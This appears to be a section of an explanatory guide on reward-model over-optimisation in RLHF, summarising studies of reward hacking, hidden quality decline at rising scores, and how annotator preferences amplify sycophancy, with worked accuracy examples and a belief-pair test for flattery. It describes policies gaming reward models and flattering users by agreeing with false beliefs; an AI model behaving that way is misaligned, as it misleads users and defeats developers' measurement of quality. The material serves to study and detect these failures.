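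*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions under which quality improves steadily, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers, instead of rising and then falling. The pattern depends on whether optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but doesn't permanently solve it, and each round helps less. The survey also cites work in which generative judges that reasoned before answering did better on validation tasks, but often lost that advantage or did worse when used to train a policy.

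*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the score can rise and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while quality falls, so the usual training charts can't reveal the decline. The developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as blind human comparisons with the starting policy, plotted against the score at regular checkpoints. A single evaluation at the end can show that the policy got worse, but not when. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest measured quality, which may come well before the highest score.

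### Mistakes learned from the annotators

Held-out accuracy measures agreement with the annotators, even when they are wrong. A common concern is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 held-out pairs contain a flattering wrong answer and a polite correction, and the annotators chose the flattering answer in 60 of them. Reward model E always prefers flattery, and model F always prefers the correction:

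| | Flattery pairs matching the label | Other pairs matching the label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 60 of 100 | 675 of 900 | 73.5% |
| Model F | 40 of 100 | 695 of 900 | 73.5% |

Models E and F are equally accurate, but model E prefers the wrong answer in all 100 flattery pairs. If model F were no better than model E on the other pairs, model F's accuracy would be two points lower, and a developer choosing by accuracy would pick model E, which rewards flattery.

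Optimisation can turn a mild preference among annotators into a strong tendency in the policy. If 60% of annotators prefer flattery, the Bradley-Terry score gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose the starting policy flatters 20% of the time and its responses are otherwise equally good. With a penalty strength of 1, the best policy flatters 27% of the time, and with 0.1 it flatters 94% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this formally and treats *N* in best-of-N sampling as another measure of optimisation pressure.

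There is some evidence that human preferences favour sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, in which agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

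However, the effect may be small and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. It is useful for a reward model to learn to agree with people who are right, so a simple count of agreeable responses would exaggerate the problem.

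*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that, in the open models it studied, much of the sycophancy was already present after pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and preference training often had little or no effect on most benchmarks. For every model, the four most sycophantic datasets were all supervised fine-tuning datasets. A sycophantic policy therefore doesn't prove that its reward model rewards flattery, and developers should test the reward model directly.

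An expert can relabel a random sample of a few hundred held-out pairs, and the developer can then compare the reward model's accuracy against the expert's labels with its accuracy against the original annotators' labels. To test for sycophancy, the developer also needs pairs in which the user states a belief that the expert has checked. In half of these pairs the belief is false and the better response politely corrects it, and in the other half the belief is true and the better response agrees. If a reward model gets 95% of the true-belief pairs right but only 55% of the false-belief pairs, it is probably rewarding agreement whether or not the belief is true. The test needs true-belief pairs because a reward model that always scored contradiction higher would get every false-belief pair right.
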